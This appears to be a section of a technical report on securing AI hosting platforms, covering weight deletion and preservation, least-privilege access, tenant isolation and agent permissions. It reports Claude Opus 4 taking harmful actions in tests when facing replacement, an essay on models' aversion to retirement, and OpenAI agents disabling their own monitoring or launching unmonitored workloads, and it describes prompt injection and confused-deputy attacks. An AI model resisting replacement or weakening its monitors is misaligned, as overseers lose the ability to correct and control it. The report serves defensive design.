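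How thoroughly storage media should be wiped depends on who might want the data. *Secure sanitisation and disposal of storage media*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that its ordinary guidance does not protect against "a skilled, well-funded laboratory". That guidance may be enough for an office computer, but the weights of a leading model are valuable enough to justify a laboratory's effort to recover them.

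For ordinary servers and storage equipment, ETSI has a separate standard, EN 303 800-2, on built-in functions for deleting data.

An accelerator's main memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, so the weights should not survive a full shutdown. They may survive if the operator reassigns the accelerator to another tenant without clearing it. ETSI's platform specification also describes a unique key in each accelerator that should not change after the factory sets it, and recommends a service that lets only a chosen accelerator decrypt a model. If the platform derives the model's key from the chip's key alone, the operator cannot destroy the model's key without destroying the chip. Someone who bought the accelerator second-hand and had the encrypted file might be able to decrypt the model. Adding a separate, erasable key would prevent this.

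### An inventory for one tuned model

Suppose the insurer's old assistant was a model with 70 billion weights, tuned on past claims. At two bytes per weight, each copy is 140 GB. The operator encrypted the finished model with a single key, but the engineers who tuned it saved ten intermediate versions, called checkpoints, without encryption. The table shows where copies might remain when the operator closes the endpoint.

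| Place | What remains | Copies of the weights | Effect of destroying the model's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Encrypted weights | 1 | Unreadable |
| Disks of eight serving machines | Encrypted weights | 8 | Unreadable |
| Backups and disaster-recovery site | Encrypted weights | 3 | Unreadable |
| Training cluster | Unencrypted checkpoints | 10 | None |
| Memory of the serving machines | Decrypted weights, recent conversations | 8 | None until the operator clears it |
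| Outside testing firm | Unencrypted copy for evaluation | 1 | None |
| Vector store | Claims documents the assistant could search | 0 | None |
| Caches and logs | Customers' questions and the answers | 0 | None |
| Tuning and test data | Past claims, including a contractor's copy | 0 | None |
| Credential store | Passwords and access tokens for the assistant | 0 | None |

Deleting the registry entry removes only one of the 31 copies. Destroying the key makes 12 copies unreadable, but 19 remain: the ten checkpoints, the eight copies in memory and the one at the testing firm. The operator can clear the memory by stopping the machines, but it has to find and wipe the checkpoints separately. It needs a contract with the testing firm to get the last copy deleted.

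The vector store is easy to overlook. This database stores passages of text as lists of numbers so that the assistant can find those relevant to a question, and it usually stores the original text too. The credentials matter because a forgotten access token may still give access to the claims database after the assistant is retired.

Backups delay deletion the longest. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Data Destruction* rules extend deletion to disaster-recovery, backup and archive systems, "subject to reasonable data lifecycle caveats". This could mean waiting for an old backup to expire.

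Some traces of a deleted assistant do not appear in any inventory of files. If the provider trained a smaller model on the assistant's answers, that model keeps part of what the assistant learned. Someone with the original model and the tuning data could also produce a close substitute for the deleted version.

### Deletion versus preservation

Someone could steal any surviving copy of a retired model's weights. The weights may also reveal personal details from the training data, even if the operator has deleted that data.

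However, deletion can destroy evidence. Anthropic found one of its 2026 security incidents in August by searching records from January. Logs can show what a model did, but to find out whether it would do the same again, an investigator needs the weights and the software and settings used to run them. Researchers also need these to reproduce an old result.

Some developers have also promised to keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: users value particular models, researchers can still learn from them, the models might have morally relevant preferences, and some models have misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement. In fictional test scenarios,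 Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but took harmful actions when it had no other option. If models react this way outside tests, a policy of deleting them could create a security risk.

The promise covers storage but not continued service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It has not committed to doing the same for every model, because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in proportion to their number. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself, arguing that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it.

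Some users want developers to publish the weights of retired models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that a campaigner proposed in October that the company release the model's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. Publication would preserve the model without obliging OpenAI to run it, but OpenAI could never recall the copies or stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

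A private archive is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of EN 304 223. An operator could argue that weights it has decided to keep are not "applicable data", or that an archived model is not fully decommissioned. TC260's draft explicitly allows archives, but an open-ended promise to keep the weights would not meet its requirement for a stated retention period.

Cryptographic erasure lets an operator keep one copy of a model's weights and get rid of most of the others. The operator encrypts one copy with a new key, stores it offline with the software needed to run it, and tests that it loads. It then destroys the old key, which makes the other encrypted copies unreadable. The new key has to last as long as the archive, so the operator needs to decide who will hold it if the company is sold or closes. Anthropic's commitment does not cover what happens to the weights after that.

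## Role-based least-privilege access for people

If one engineer can train the insurer's claims assistant, approve it, deploy it and delete the record, release checks won't stop that engineer or anyone who steals the engineer's password. Under the principle of least privilege, the operator gives each person only the permissions their job needs. On a platform with hundreds of staff, operators usually assign these permissions by role.

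### Users, roles and permissions

Role-based access control starts from three sets:

- U is the set of users, who in this section are people.
- R is the set of roles, such as researcher or release manager.
- P is the set of permissions. Each permission is an action on an object, such as reading the weights of one model.

Two lists connect the sets. The user assignment, UA, contains a pair (u, r) for every user u who holds a role r. The permission assignment, PA, contains a pair (p, r) for every permission p that a role r carries. A user may act only if one of their roles carries the permission:

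u may use p if and only if some role r exists with (u, r) in UA and (p, r) in PA

Suppose Maya has the researcher role, which lets her start training jobs but not approve releases. If she moves to another department, an administrator removes that one role and does not have to search for every permission she ever received.

Roles also make permissions easier to check. With 200 staff and 40 permissions, separate lists for each person could contain up to 8,000 entries in total. If each person instead has one of five roles, the operator has 200 role assignments and at most 200 permission assignments to check.

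The drawback of role-based access is that everyone in a role gets the same permissions, including some that only a few of them need. If the researcher role includes permission to stop any training job, every researcher can stop their colleagues' jobs. The operator can define narrower roles, perhaps one for each project, but hundreds of narrow roles are as hard to check as individual permissions.

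### Separation of duties

Separation of duties splits a sensitive action so that nobody can complete it alone. In the formal model, the operator lists pairs of conflicting roles and forbids anyone to hold both:

if r₁ and r₂ conflict, no user u has both (u, r₁) and (u, r₂) in UA

For example, the researcher and release manager roles conflict because someone who held both could approve their own model. A looser version of the rule lets one person hold both roles but not use them on the same piece of work. Maya could then approve a colleague's model but not her own. Small teams often need the looser version because they have too few people for the strict one.

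Either version fails if a single role permits both halves of the action, or if one person has two accounts, since the platform counts them as two users. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix therefore recommends a unique identifier for every identity. Where people have to share an account, it recommends a checkout procedure that assigns the account to one person for a set time.

### Clause 5.1.2 of the ETSI specification

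ETSI makes least privilege a "shall" requirement in clause 5.1.2 of TS 104 033, with four specific rules:

- Manufacturers disable external physical interfaces, such as JTAG ports, after manufacture. Engineers use a JTAG port to test and debug a chip, and an attacker who connects to a working one may be able to read its memory.
- The platform allows only authorised access through the physical interface.
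- Nobody may remotely access an account with root privilege.
- Only identified and authenticated parties, whose authorisation the platform has verified, can reach its resources.

The two rules on physical interfaces are hard to reconcile, because a port that the manufacturer has disabled needs no access control. A server also can't work with its network sockets disabled. ETSI probably means that debugging ports should be disabled and access to the remaining ports controlled, but the clause does not say so.

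The root rule is more seriously ambiguous about which accounts it covers. On Linux, engineers commonly log in under their own names and use the sudo command to run particular commands as root. If an "account with root privilege" is any account that can use sudo, staff would have to walk to a machine each time they needed sudo. If the phrase covers only the root account, an engineer with unrestricted sudo has the same power as root from a laptop at home. An operator could reasonably allow remote sudo only for a short list of commands each role needs.

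ETSI justifies the ban on the grounds that root privilege violates the principle of least privilege. It cites a provision that is only a recommendation in its consumer-device standard, so the rule is stricter for data-centre platforms than for consumer devices.

The clause does not mention roles, separation of duties or time limits. ETSI restricts administrators in a few other places. For example, the platform's log service must be able to limit what they can do with AI-related logs. An informative annex also describes a form of confidential computing in which only the owner of a protected environment can access it, which excludes the operating system's root administrator. Hardware enforces this restriction, so it is stronger than a rule about roles, but ETSI does not require it.

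### The AI Controls Matrix and HITRUST

The AI Controls Matrix has 18 controls on identity and access, which cover most of what ETSI leaves out. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends separate roles for taking in data, developing models and deploying them, with restrictions on combining roles such as developer and production administrator. No single person should request, approve and apply the same privilege. Privileged users need multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, as well as a password.

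The matrix also involves customers in approving high-risk access. The insurer would have to approve a request from the operator's staff before they could get administrative access to its tenant or encryption keys, and it would be told the purpose when the access became active. The control applies only to roles that both sides have agreed on, so the insurer has to negotiate the list before signing the contract.

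If the operator allows staff to alter a model's answers, it needs a dedicated role for this AI-specific privilege, and the people who hold that role should not authorise or review the changes. Otherwise, someone could change the assistant's decision on a claim without touching the model.

HITRUST, an American security certification body, requires organisations to restrict who can access and modify deployed AI models according to least privilege. Their policies must cover approvals, revocations, periodic reviews and multi-factor authentication or something similarly strong. Assessors check that these policies exist, written or unwritten, and then test whether organisations apply them, using samples where possible.

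HITRUST's wording covers deployed models, so it may not apply to an unfinished model on a training cluster. RAND covers that case with a control calling for role-based access and least privilege in both model repositories and training environments.

### Five roles and eight actions

The matrix below is a first attempt at roles for the platform that hosts the insurer's assistant. "With approval" means someone in a different role has to agree each time.

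| Action | Researcher | Release manager | Platform operator | Security auditor | Tenant administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training job | Own project | No | No | No | No |
| Read model weights | With approval | No | No | No | No |
| Approve a release | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deploy an approved model | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change a filter | No | No | Yes | No | Own tenant |
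| Read logs | Own project | No | Yes | Yes | Own tenant |
| Delete logs | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Give someone a role | No | No | With approval | No | Own tenant |

Most of the matrix separates duties as intended. Researchers cannot approve their own models, the release manager cannot deploy models, and platform operators cannot make themselves release managers without someone else's agreement.

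The conflict is in the platform operator's column. An operator could switch off the filter that stops the assistant from revealing other customers' details, copy those details through ordinary questions, restore the filter and delete the logs. A ban on holding conflicting roles would not prevent this, because a single role can both change the filter and delete the logs.

The fix is to change the operator's "Yes" for deleting logs to "No", so that nobody holds that permission permanently. Logs then expire after a fixed period. If a log has to be deleted sooner, for example because an employee pasted a customer's medical record into it, the security auditor authorises the deletion and a platform operator carries it out, so neither can do it alone. Permission to turn logging off needs the same restriction, because an operator who can stop logging can avoid leaving a record without deleting anything.

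The operator can find such conflicts by comparing permissions in pairs. Eight permissions make 28 pairs, which a person can check in an afternoon. Forty make 780, so a larger platform needs a list of dangerous pairs and software that checks each user's combined roles against it.

The matrix also shows only what the access system allows. It lists "No" for platform operators reading weights, but someone who administers a machine can usually read its disks. The "No" is true only if the weights are encrypted and the operators cannot get the key.

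### Temporary elevation and two-person approval

Some tasks need more permissions than any everyday role should have. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends granting privileged roles only for a limited period, which is called just-in-time access. An engineer requests the role, states a reason and waits for approval. The platform then adds the engineer to the role and removes them when the time is up. If nobody holds a privileged role between tasks, the platform has "zero standing privileges".

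Suppose 20 engineers each need administrator rights for two hours a week. If they hold the rights permanently, an attacker who steals one of their passwords can use those rights at any hour. Across all 20 accounts, that is 20 × 168 = 3,360 account-hours of exposure a week. Temporary elevation cuts the total to 40, a reduction of almost 99%. The real benefit is smaller, because an intruder on an engineer's laptop can wait for the next elevation or request one in the engineer's name.

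Requiring another person's approval makes it harder to get a false request through. This works best when the approver sees exactly what will happen, such as the command or the model's hash, and not just the requester's description. If any one of 30 colleagues can approve a request, an intruder needs to find only one who clicks without reading. A smaller group is safer but slower to respond, and nobody in it may be available at night.

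### Emergency accounts

An emergency account gives staff a way in when the normal access system has failed. If the login service is down, for example, nobody can log in to repair it or approve a temporary role. The account therefore has to work independently of that service, so it avoids most of the usual checks and is attractive to attackers.

Organizations typically seal the emergency account's password in a safe and give the matching hardware key to a different person. Any use of the account alerts the security team, and staff change the password afterwards. They also need to test the account from time to time so that they don't discover during an emergency that the password has expired.

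The Cloud Security Alliance's access guidance covers only parts of this. For incident response, it recommends temporary elevated access that expires automatically. It also asks for break-glass procedures, but only for "accessing and modifying log files in emergency situations". This is an odd choice, because investigators need unaltered logs most after an emergency. Copying the logs would usually be enough, and an operator that allows changes should preserve the originals.

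ETSI has no provision on emergency accounts. It bans remote root access, so anyone who needed root in an emergency would have to be at the machine. An operator with an unstaffed edge site therefore has to plan how to get someone there.

### Access reviews and excess privilege

People tend to gain permissions as they change projects and rarely ask to have old ones removed. In an access review, the owner of each resource checks who has access and removes anyone who no longer needs it. The AI Controls Matrix requires a review at least once a year and after significant changes, and gives quarterly reviews as an example. HITRUST calls for periodic reviews without setting an interval.

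If access is reviewed annually, someone who changes teams the day after a review could keep their old access for almost a year. The matrix therefore has a separate control for revoking access promptly, which can start automatically when the personnel system records a move or departure. The operator removes administrator rights first, then ordinary roles. It also has to close open sessions and cancel access tokens, or the person may stay connected after losing the role.

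Reviews fail when a manager receives a list of 300 permissions and approves them all. A simple measure can direct attention to the worst cases:

excess privilege = permissions granted but unused ÷ permissions granted

If a release manager has 40 permissions and used 12 of them in the past 90 days, the excess is 28 ÷ 40, or 70%. Removing 20 of the unused permissions would lower it to 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. The matrix recommends revoking unused permissions but doesn't give a formula or target for the excess.

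The measure counts permission to copy model weights the same as permission to view a dashboard, so an engineer with an excess of only 10% may still hold the most dangerous permission on the platform. It also counts necessary but rarely used permissions, such as the right to restore a backup, as excessive. Someone who abuses a permission lowers their score, because the permission then counts as used. The measure helps in choosing whom to review first, but a person who knows the work still has to decide which permissions to remove.

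### The ByteDance case

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, accused an intern, Tian Keyu, of disrupting its model training. According to the company's internal notice of 5 November 2024, quoted in Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), Tian was unhappy with how his team shared its resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs. ByteDance had dismissed him by August.

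Rumours spread that the attack had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost over ten million dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated, as 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports. The company also said the attack had affected only internal research, not its online services or main large models, according to DoNews' *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”：以暴制暴* (2026).

ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. The court of first instance rejected both claims but ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his internship pay. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

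Tian and his former colleagues disagree about what he did. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days, using a program GPT had helped him write. He said this intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their jobs, and that the team's leader had not solved the problem. He denied touching anyone else's experiments.

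Hours later, former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters that named five of them as witnesses. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected the copy of PyTorch shared by the whole training cluster. They say Tian used sudo to replace the installed files, then reset the files' dates to hide the change. One alteration allegedly doubled the size of the gradients, the corrections a model makes as it learns, while the logs showed normal values. These are one side's claims, and neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网科技 published its report.

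In both accounts, interns could interfere with work that was not theirs. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that Tian says the other intern had administrator rights, and that Tian, who was not an administrator, could stop that intern's jobs. Dividing staff into researchers, release managers and operators would not have prevented this, because two interns on one research team would probably have had the same role. Each permission has to specify which objects it covers, so that researchers can stop their own jobs but not a colleague's.

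If the colleagues are right, the shared software needed protection as well. Researchers have to run PyTorch, but they do not need permission to overwrite the shared copy. An operator can make that copy read-only and require the same approval for changes as for a model release. ETSI's ban on remote root access would have helped only if read strictly enough to cover sudo.

The colleagues say they found altered code on one machine on 30 July, and that the login records showed only its owner and Tian. This evidence depended on each person having their own account, since a shared login would not have identified who had used it. The records showed only that Tian had been on the machine, not that he had altered the code. Huxiu reports that when the team's leader asked him why he had been on it, he said he had wanted to study the code. The colleagues say they found suspicious scripts in his personal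 directory the next day.

ByteDance's lawsuit is a civil case, but sabotage of this kind can also be a crime. In a separate case, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls this Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model.

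### The cost to research speed

Researchers often don't know in advance which data, weights or machines an experiment will need, so strict access rules can interrupt them several times a week. If 50 researchers each make two requests a week and wait half an hour for each approval, they wait a total of 50 hours a week, more than one person's working week. They lose less time if they have other work to do while they wait, but the loss is greater if an expensive cluster stands idle.

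The operator can shorten the wait by automatically approving low-risk requests with an expiry date and keeping human approval for dangerous ones. If 90 of the 100 weekly requests qualify, the total falls to five hours. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends assigning roles automatically when people join and recording the purpose of each access. If the records show that researchers on one project request the same dataset every week, the operator can add that access to their role.

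Platforms can also let people use an asset without copying it. A researcher can start a training job that loads the weights on the cluster without approval, and needs approval only to read the weights file directly. This removes many approval requests, but the researcher's code might write the weights to another location, so the platform also has to restrict where a job can send data.

Loose access can slow research too. Tian's former colleagues say that during the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked shifts around the clock to find out why training kept failing. The faults looked like random hardware or software errors, so some staff began to doubt their own technical judgement.

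## Access for tenants, programs and AI agents

People account for only a small part of the access to a platform. When a customer asks the insurer's claims assistant a question, a web application calls the model, a search tool fetches claims documents and a logging program stores the exchange. Each program presents a credential, such as a key or token, without anyone logging in. A million questions a day would therefore involve three million uses of a credential, while the platform's staff might log in a few thousand times.

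### Service identities

A service identity is the account or credential under which a program acts. The formal access model treats it as another user, but it is harder to manage than a human account. A program can't confirm a login on a phone, so a service identity usually has no second factor. It also has no personnel record, so no resignation or transfer prompts anyone to remove its access. Engineers also put off replacing keys because any program still using the old key will stop working.

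Many of these credentials leak. The security company GitGuardian found about 23.8 million keys, passwords and other secrets in code that developers published on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). About 4.6% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned, or roughly 3.2 million, contained at least one secret. The count doesn't show how many of the secrets still worked, but an earlier academic study found that many stayed valid long after publication.

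Service identities also tend to have more permissions than they need. Cloud providers create some of them automatically, and broad permissions spare customers the work of finding out what each service requires. The security company XM Cyber found that a user with minimal permissions on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models, could take over powerful identities that Google manages. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that the identity Vertex AI assigns to a customer's AI agent had excessive permissions by default.

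One identity with too many permissions can expose a whole cluster. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's technical report identified a shared credential with full administrator rights.

### Short-lived credentials and narrow permissions

A platform can replace permanent keys with tokens that expire. When a program starts, it proves its identity to an issuing service, for example with a signed statement from the software that launched it. The service returns a token that allows only certain actions and expires after perhaps 15 minutes. The program requests a new token before the old one expires.

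A one-year key stolen at a random moment will work for another six months on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. That is still long enough for an automated attack. The Hugging Face intruder took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or 2.7 a minute, which would allow about 40 actions in a token's full 15 minutes. An intruder who controls the program's machine can also keep requesting new tokens in the program's name.

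The operator therefore has to limit what each token permits. The software that serves the insurer's model needs to read one set of weights and write to one log, so it should have its own identity with only those permissions. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and tokens tied to individual users instead of shared administrator tokens.

User-specific tokens help with the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions acts for someone who has fewer. If the assistant's own identity can read every claim, a customer might get it to reveal someone else's, and the claims database would allow the request because the assistant has permission. If the assistant instead presents a token for that customer, the database can reject the request.

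### Credential brokers

An AI agent often needs access to outside services. If a developer pastes a service's key into the agent's instructions, the key becomes part of the text the model processes, and copies can end up in conversation histories, logs, error messages and code the model writes. The model may also reveal the key by mistake or because of a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page the model reads.

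A credential broker keeps the key out of that text. The agent requests a connection by name, such as "GitHub". A trusted component outside the agent's environment adds the key to the request and sends it only to the address registered for that connection. The agent receives only the reply.

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, in their own account on 27 September 2026. They ran two experiments in which code in a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) could use one connection, to GitHub in one experiment and to FRED, an economic-data service, in the other. They set the expected outcome of every probe beforehand.

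All 16 probes, covering seven types of control, had the expected security outcome. The GitHub connection worked, but the tests found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, or in the request as the code had prepared it. Three test services that send back whatever they receive returned no key either. The working connection matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have passed the leak tests.

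The FRED connection did not leak anything, but it failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The paper scored security separately from whether a connection worked, but its count includes one probe of a working connection. That probe passed, so the FRED failure is evidently not among the 16.

This is limited evidence for the design. The study did not test what happens when a service redirects a request or when an attacker controls the registered address, and it did not verify how the vault separates tenants. The paper calls the study small and says it cannot support an estimate of how often the vault would fail.

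A broker also does not reduce what the key permits, so an agent can still delete a company's files through it if the key allows deletion. The paper rates several risks before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. It estimates that the vault reduces the risk from pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the risk from connections with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15.

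### Separating tenants

Clauses 5.2.2 to 5.2.4 of ETSI's platform specification, TS 104 033, deal with tenants that share machines. The table shows which of these clauses' main provisions are mandatory.

| Provision | Clause | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| No tenant can access another tenant's content | 5.2.2 | Shall |
| Each tenant manages its own keys | 5.2.2 | Should |
| Tenants cannot easily discover that other tenants exist | 5.2.2 | Should |
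| Only a designated accelerator can decrypt a model | 5.2.2 | Should |
| The platform processes AI assets in isolated environments | 5.2.3 | Shall |
| The platform protects the link between processor and accelerator | 5.2.3 | Should |
| Each tenant has exclusive use of its share of an accelerator, up to a quota | 5.2.4 | Shall |
| Hardware, not just software, enforces the isolation | 5.2.4 | Should |
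| The platform separates network traffic to remote accelerators | 5.2.4 | Shall |

The wording weakens two of the mandatory provisions. The ban on access to another tenant's content appears in a list that the service only "should" satisfy. The rules on exclusive use and quotas appear under the label "EXAMPLE 1", and examples in a standard normally illustrate requirements without adding any. ETSI probably meant both to be binding, since it stresses the importance of separation in a shared data centre. A customer that wants certainty should put both provisions in its contract.

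If each tenant has its own encryption key, another tenant that obtains the insurer's model file by mistake cannot read it. Tenants can also authorise other users through the interface that ETSI describes for creating and deleting keys. The protection ends when the platform decrypts the model to run it. If the platform decrypts files automatically for an authorised identity, anyone who steals that identity can get the decrypted files.

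Hardware-bound decryption uses the unique key in each accelerator to restrict a model to chosen chips. ETSI recommends this mainly for edge sites, where a model provider may not trust everyone with access to the building. Someone who copies the model file can't decrypt it on another machine, but someone who steals the whole machine also gets the accelerator needed to decrypt it. If the chip fails, nobody can decrypt that copy.

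### Sharing an accelerator

Operators often share one accelerator among several tenants. The platform can let tenants take turns on the whole chip, or give each tenant a fixed part of the chip's processing units and memory. ETSI recommends the fixed division. If tenants take turns, the platform has to clear any data left in memory before the next tenant starts.

Fixed shares can leave capacity idle. If four tenants each have a quarter of a chip and are busy 30% of the time, the chip does only 30% of the work it could. An operator might reserve fixed shares for sensitive models and let a single company's departments take turns.

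Quotas stop one tenant from using up the memory or processing time that others need. According to ETSI's annex, an error or a malicious user in one tenant's share should not affect the others. ETSI also recommends isolating prompts, data and the model's reasoning from each other to prevent injection attacks. Isolating these is harder than dividing memory, because a language model normally receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of text.

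### Confidential computing

Confidential computing processes data in an area of the machine that the chips isolate from other software. ETSI's annex describes how a platform sets up such an environment across the main processor and an accelerator:

1. An administrator requests the environment. The platform checks the administrator's permission and whether enough capacity is free.
2. The main processor measures its software, typically by hashing it, and creates a protected area.
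3. The accelerator does the same and sends its measurement to the processor.
4. Software in the processor's protected area verifies the accelerator's measurement.
5. If the security policy requires encryption between the two, they agree on a key for the data they exchange.

Encryption is optional because the platform can isolate the link instead.

The isolation shuts out both the root administrator and the administrator of the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into virtual machines. The insurer could therefore run its model on the operator's hardware without letting the operator's staff read the weights or the claims. As with remote attestation, the insurer should check the measurements before it releases the model's key.

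With confidential computing, a tenant no longer has to trust the operator's administrators, but it does have to trust the chip manufacturer's design and signing keys. The operator can still switch the machine off, so confidential computing doesn't guarantee that the service stays available.

A protected environment also doesn't make the program inside it safe. If a fault in the claims assistant reveals one customer's details to another, it will still do so there. Someone could still try to copy the model or extract training data by asking it questions, a risk that ETSI assigns to a separate detection service. And if the operator cannot see inside the environment, its security staff cannot check it for misuse, so the tenant has to run its own monitoring or agree which records leave the environment.

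ITU-T is drafting *Guidelines for large language model data security based on confidential computing* (2025), working name X.LLMCC. The guidelines are meant to make different manufacturers' systems compatible and to define how those systems prove what software they are running. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Vivo, OPPO and ZTE support the draft, as does CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. In January 2026 ITU-T listed it as under study, with completion due in December 2027.

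### Isolation failures on hosting services

The cloud security company Wiz found isolation flaws in three AI hosting services: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. According to SC Media, Wiz's researchers believe such services are especially prone to these flaws because running a customer's model amounts to running any code the customer chooses. SAP has fixed the flaws in its service.

Replicate runs models that its users upload. Each model ran beside a trusted program that gave it instructions and used secret tokens to communicate with Replicate's other systems. In January 2024 Wiz reported that the model and the program shared a network and that the program's internal traffic was unencrypted, so a malicious model could have read the tokens. According to *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, posted by Replicate staff nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, the company knew the traffic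 needed encryption but thought that network isolation gave it more time to add it.

Replicate removed the models' privileged network access on 2 February, less than 24 hours after Wiz advised it. By 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from the models. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The delay in encrypting was reasonable only if the isolation worked, and apparently nobody had tested whether it did.

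Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google Vertex AI software that customers run themselves. The software chose a storage location for an uploaded model without checking that the location belonged to the customer. An outsider could have received the model and replaced it with a harmful one. The identity that served the model also had the broadest scope Google Cloud offers. In its own test environment, Unit 42 could use that identity to read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one complete set of trained weights.

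Google made the storage names unpredictable on 31 March 2026 and added an ownership check on 15 April. Both fixes changed the upload software and left the serving identity's permissions as they were. Customers have to install the new version everywhere they use the software, including notebooks and training pipelines, as The Hacker News (2026) advises. The flaw was the second of its kind in Vertex AI that year. Checking the model provider's signature before loading the model, which ETSI recommends, would have caught a replaced file.

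The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI later disclosed, began with a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that processes datasets ran code from it, and the intruder then obtained service credentials and spread to several internal clusters. Hugging Face closed the routes that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on what may run on its clusters. It found no tampering with public models or datasets.

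A check for separation between customers might have missed all three problems. At Replicate, the model was not isolated enough from one of the operator's own programs. At Google, the error was on the customer's side of the service, and at Hugging Face, broad credentials let a compromise of one machine spread to several clusters. An operator has to test these connections as well as the boundary between customers.

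### Why least privilege is hard for AI agents

An agent usually receives its task as a sentence, and the platform has to decide which permissions the task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a phone app, whose developer knows what it is for and chooses its permissions from a list. A reviewer can inspect the app's code to see whether it needs them. An agent works out its steps during the task, so a reviewer has no fixed code to inspect.

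In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where developers track their work, and say that the work is done. The agent needs access to the user's account only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs permission to write.

The platform could erase the agent's context (the text it has accumulated so far) and work out new permissions from the second request alone. This is secure, but the agent loses information it may need. If the agent keeps its context, that includes the issue page, which a stranger may have written, and an instruction hidden there could influence the new permissions.

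The agent might also find that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to read both. That could be good work or the result of a prompt injection. To tell which, the platform must determine where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably trace an instruction to its source.

Christodorescu and colleagues propose formal languages for writing permissions, so that software can calculate how each new request changes an agent's total access. Another program would translate the user's instructions into such a language. Both are still research problems, and a translation can be wrong. For example, "Settle this claim if the photos look fine" might or might not include permission to pay.

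Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write a program for the whole task before it acts. Security software can then analyse where the program would send data and whether the program matches the user's goal. This works only if the agent's tools have clear meanings, such as "send email". It is much harder with an agent that clicks on a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

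A system called ceLLMate limits what AI agents can do in a web browser. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a message to the website, and ceLLMate checks those messages against the agent's permissions. It relies on the website's developers to describe what the messages do. Working out the right permissions from the user's request is still unsolved.

Asking a language model to approve each action is easier than using fixed rules, but less reliable. If the model wrongly allows 1% of forbidden actions, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend fixed rules outside the model that check the destination, the type of action, the tenant, the amount of data and the user's own rights. A person should also approve the most dangerous actions, such as deletions, transfers and bulk exports.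 For the insurer, the agent could read one claim and draft a decision, but an employee would have to approve any payment.

### Agents and their monitors

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitor them. A monitored program must therefore have no rights over its monitor, including the rights to stop it, change its settings or decide who receives its alerts. Those rights should belong to a separate identity that the agent cannot use, which applies separation of duties to programs.

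The rule has to cover any program that the agent starts. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI acknowledged it had not properly enforced monitoring on workloads launched by its agents. In several cases the agent was still monitored but the new workload was not. A platform can prevent this by automatically attaching the monitor whenever a workload starts and giving the agent no setting to turn it off.

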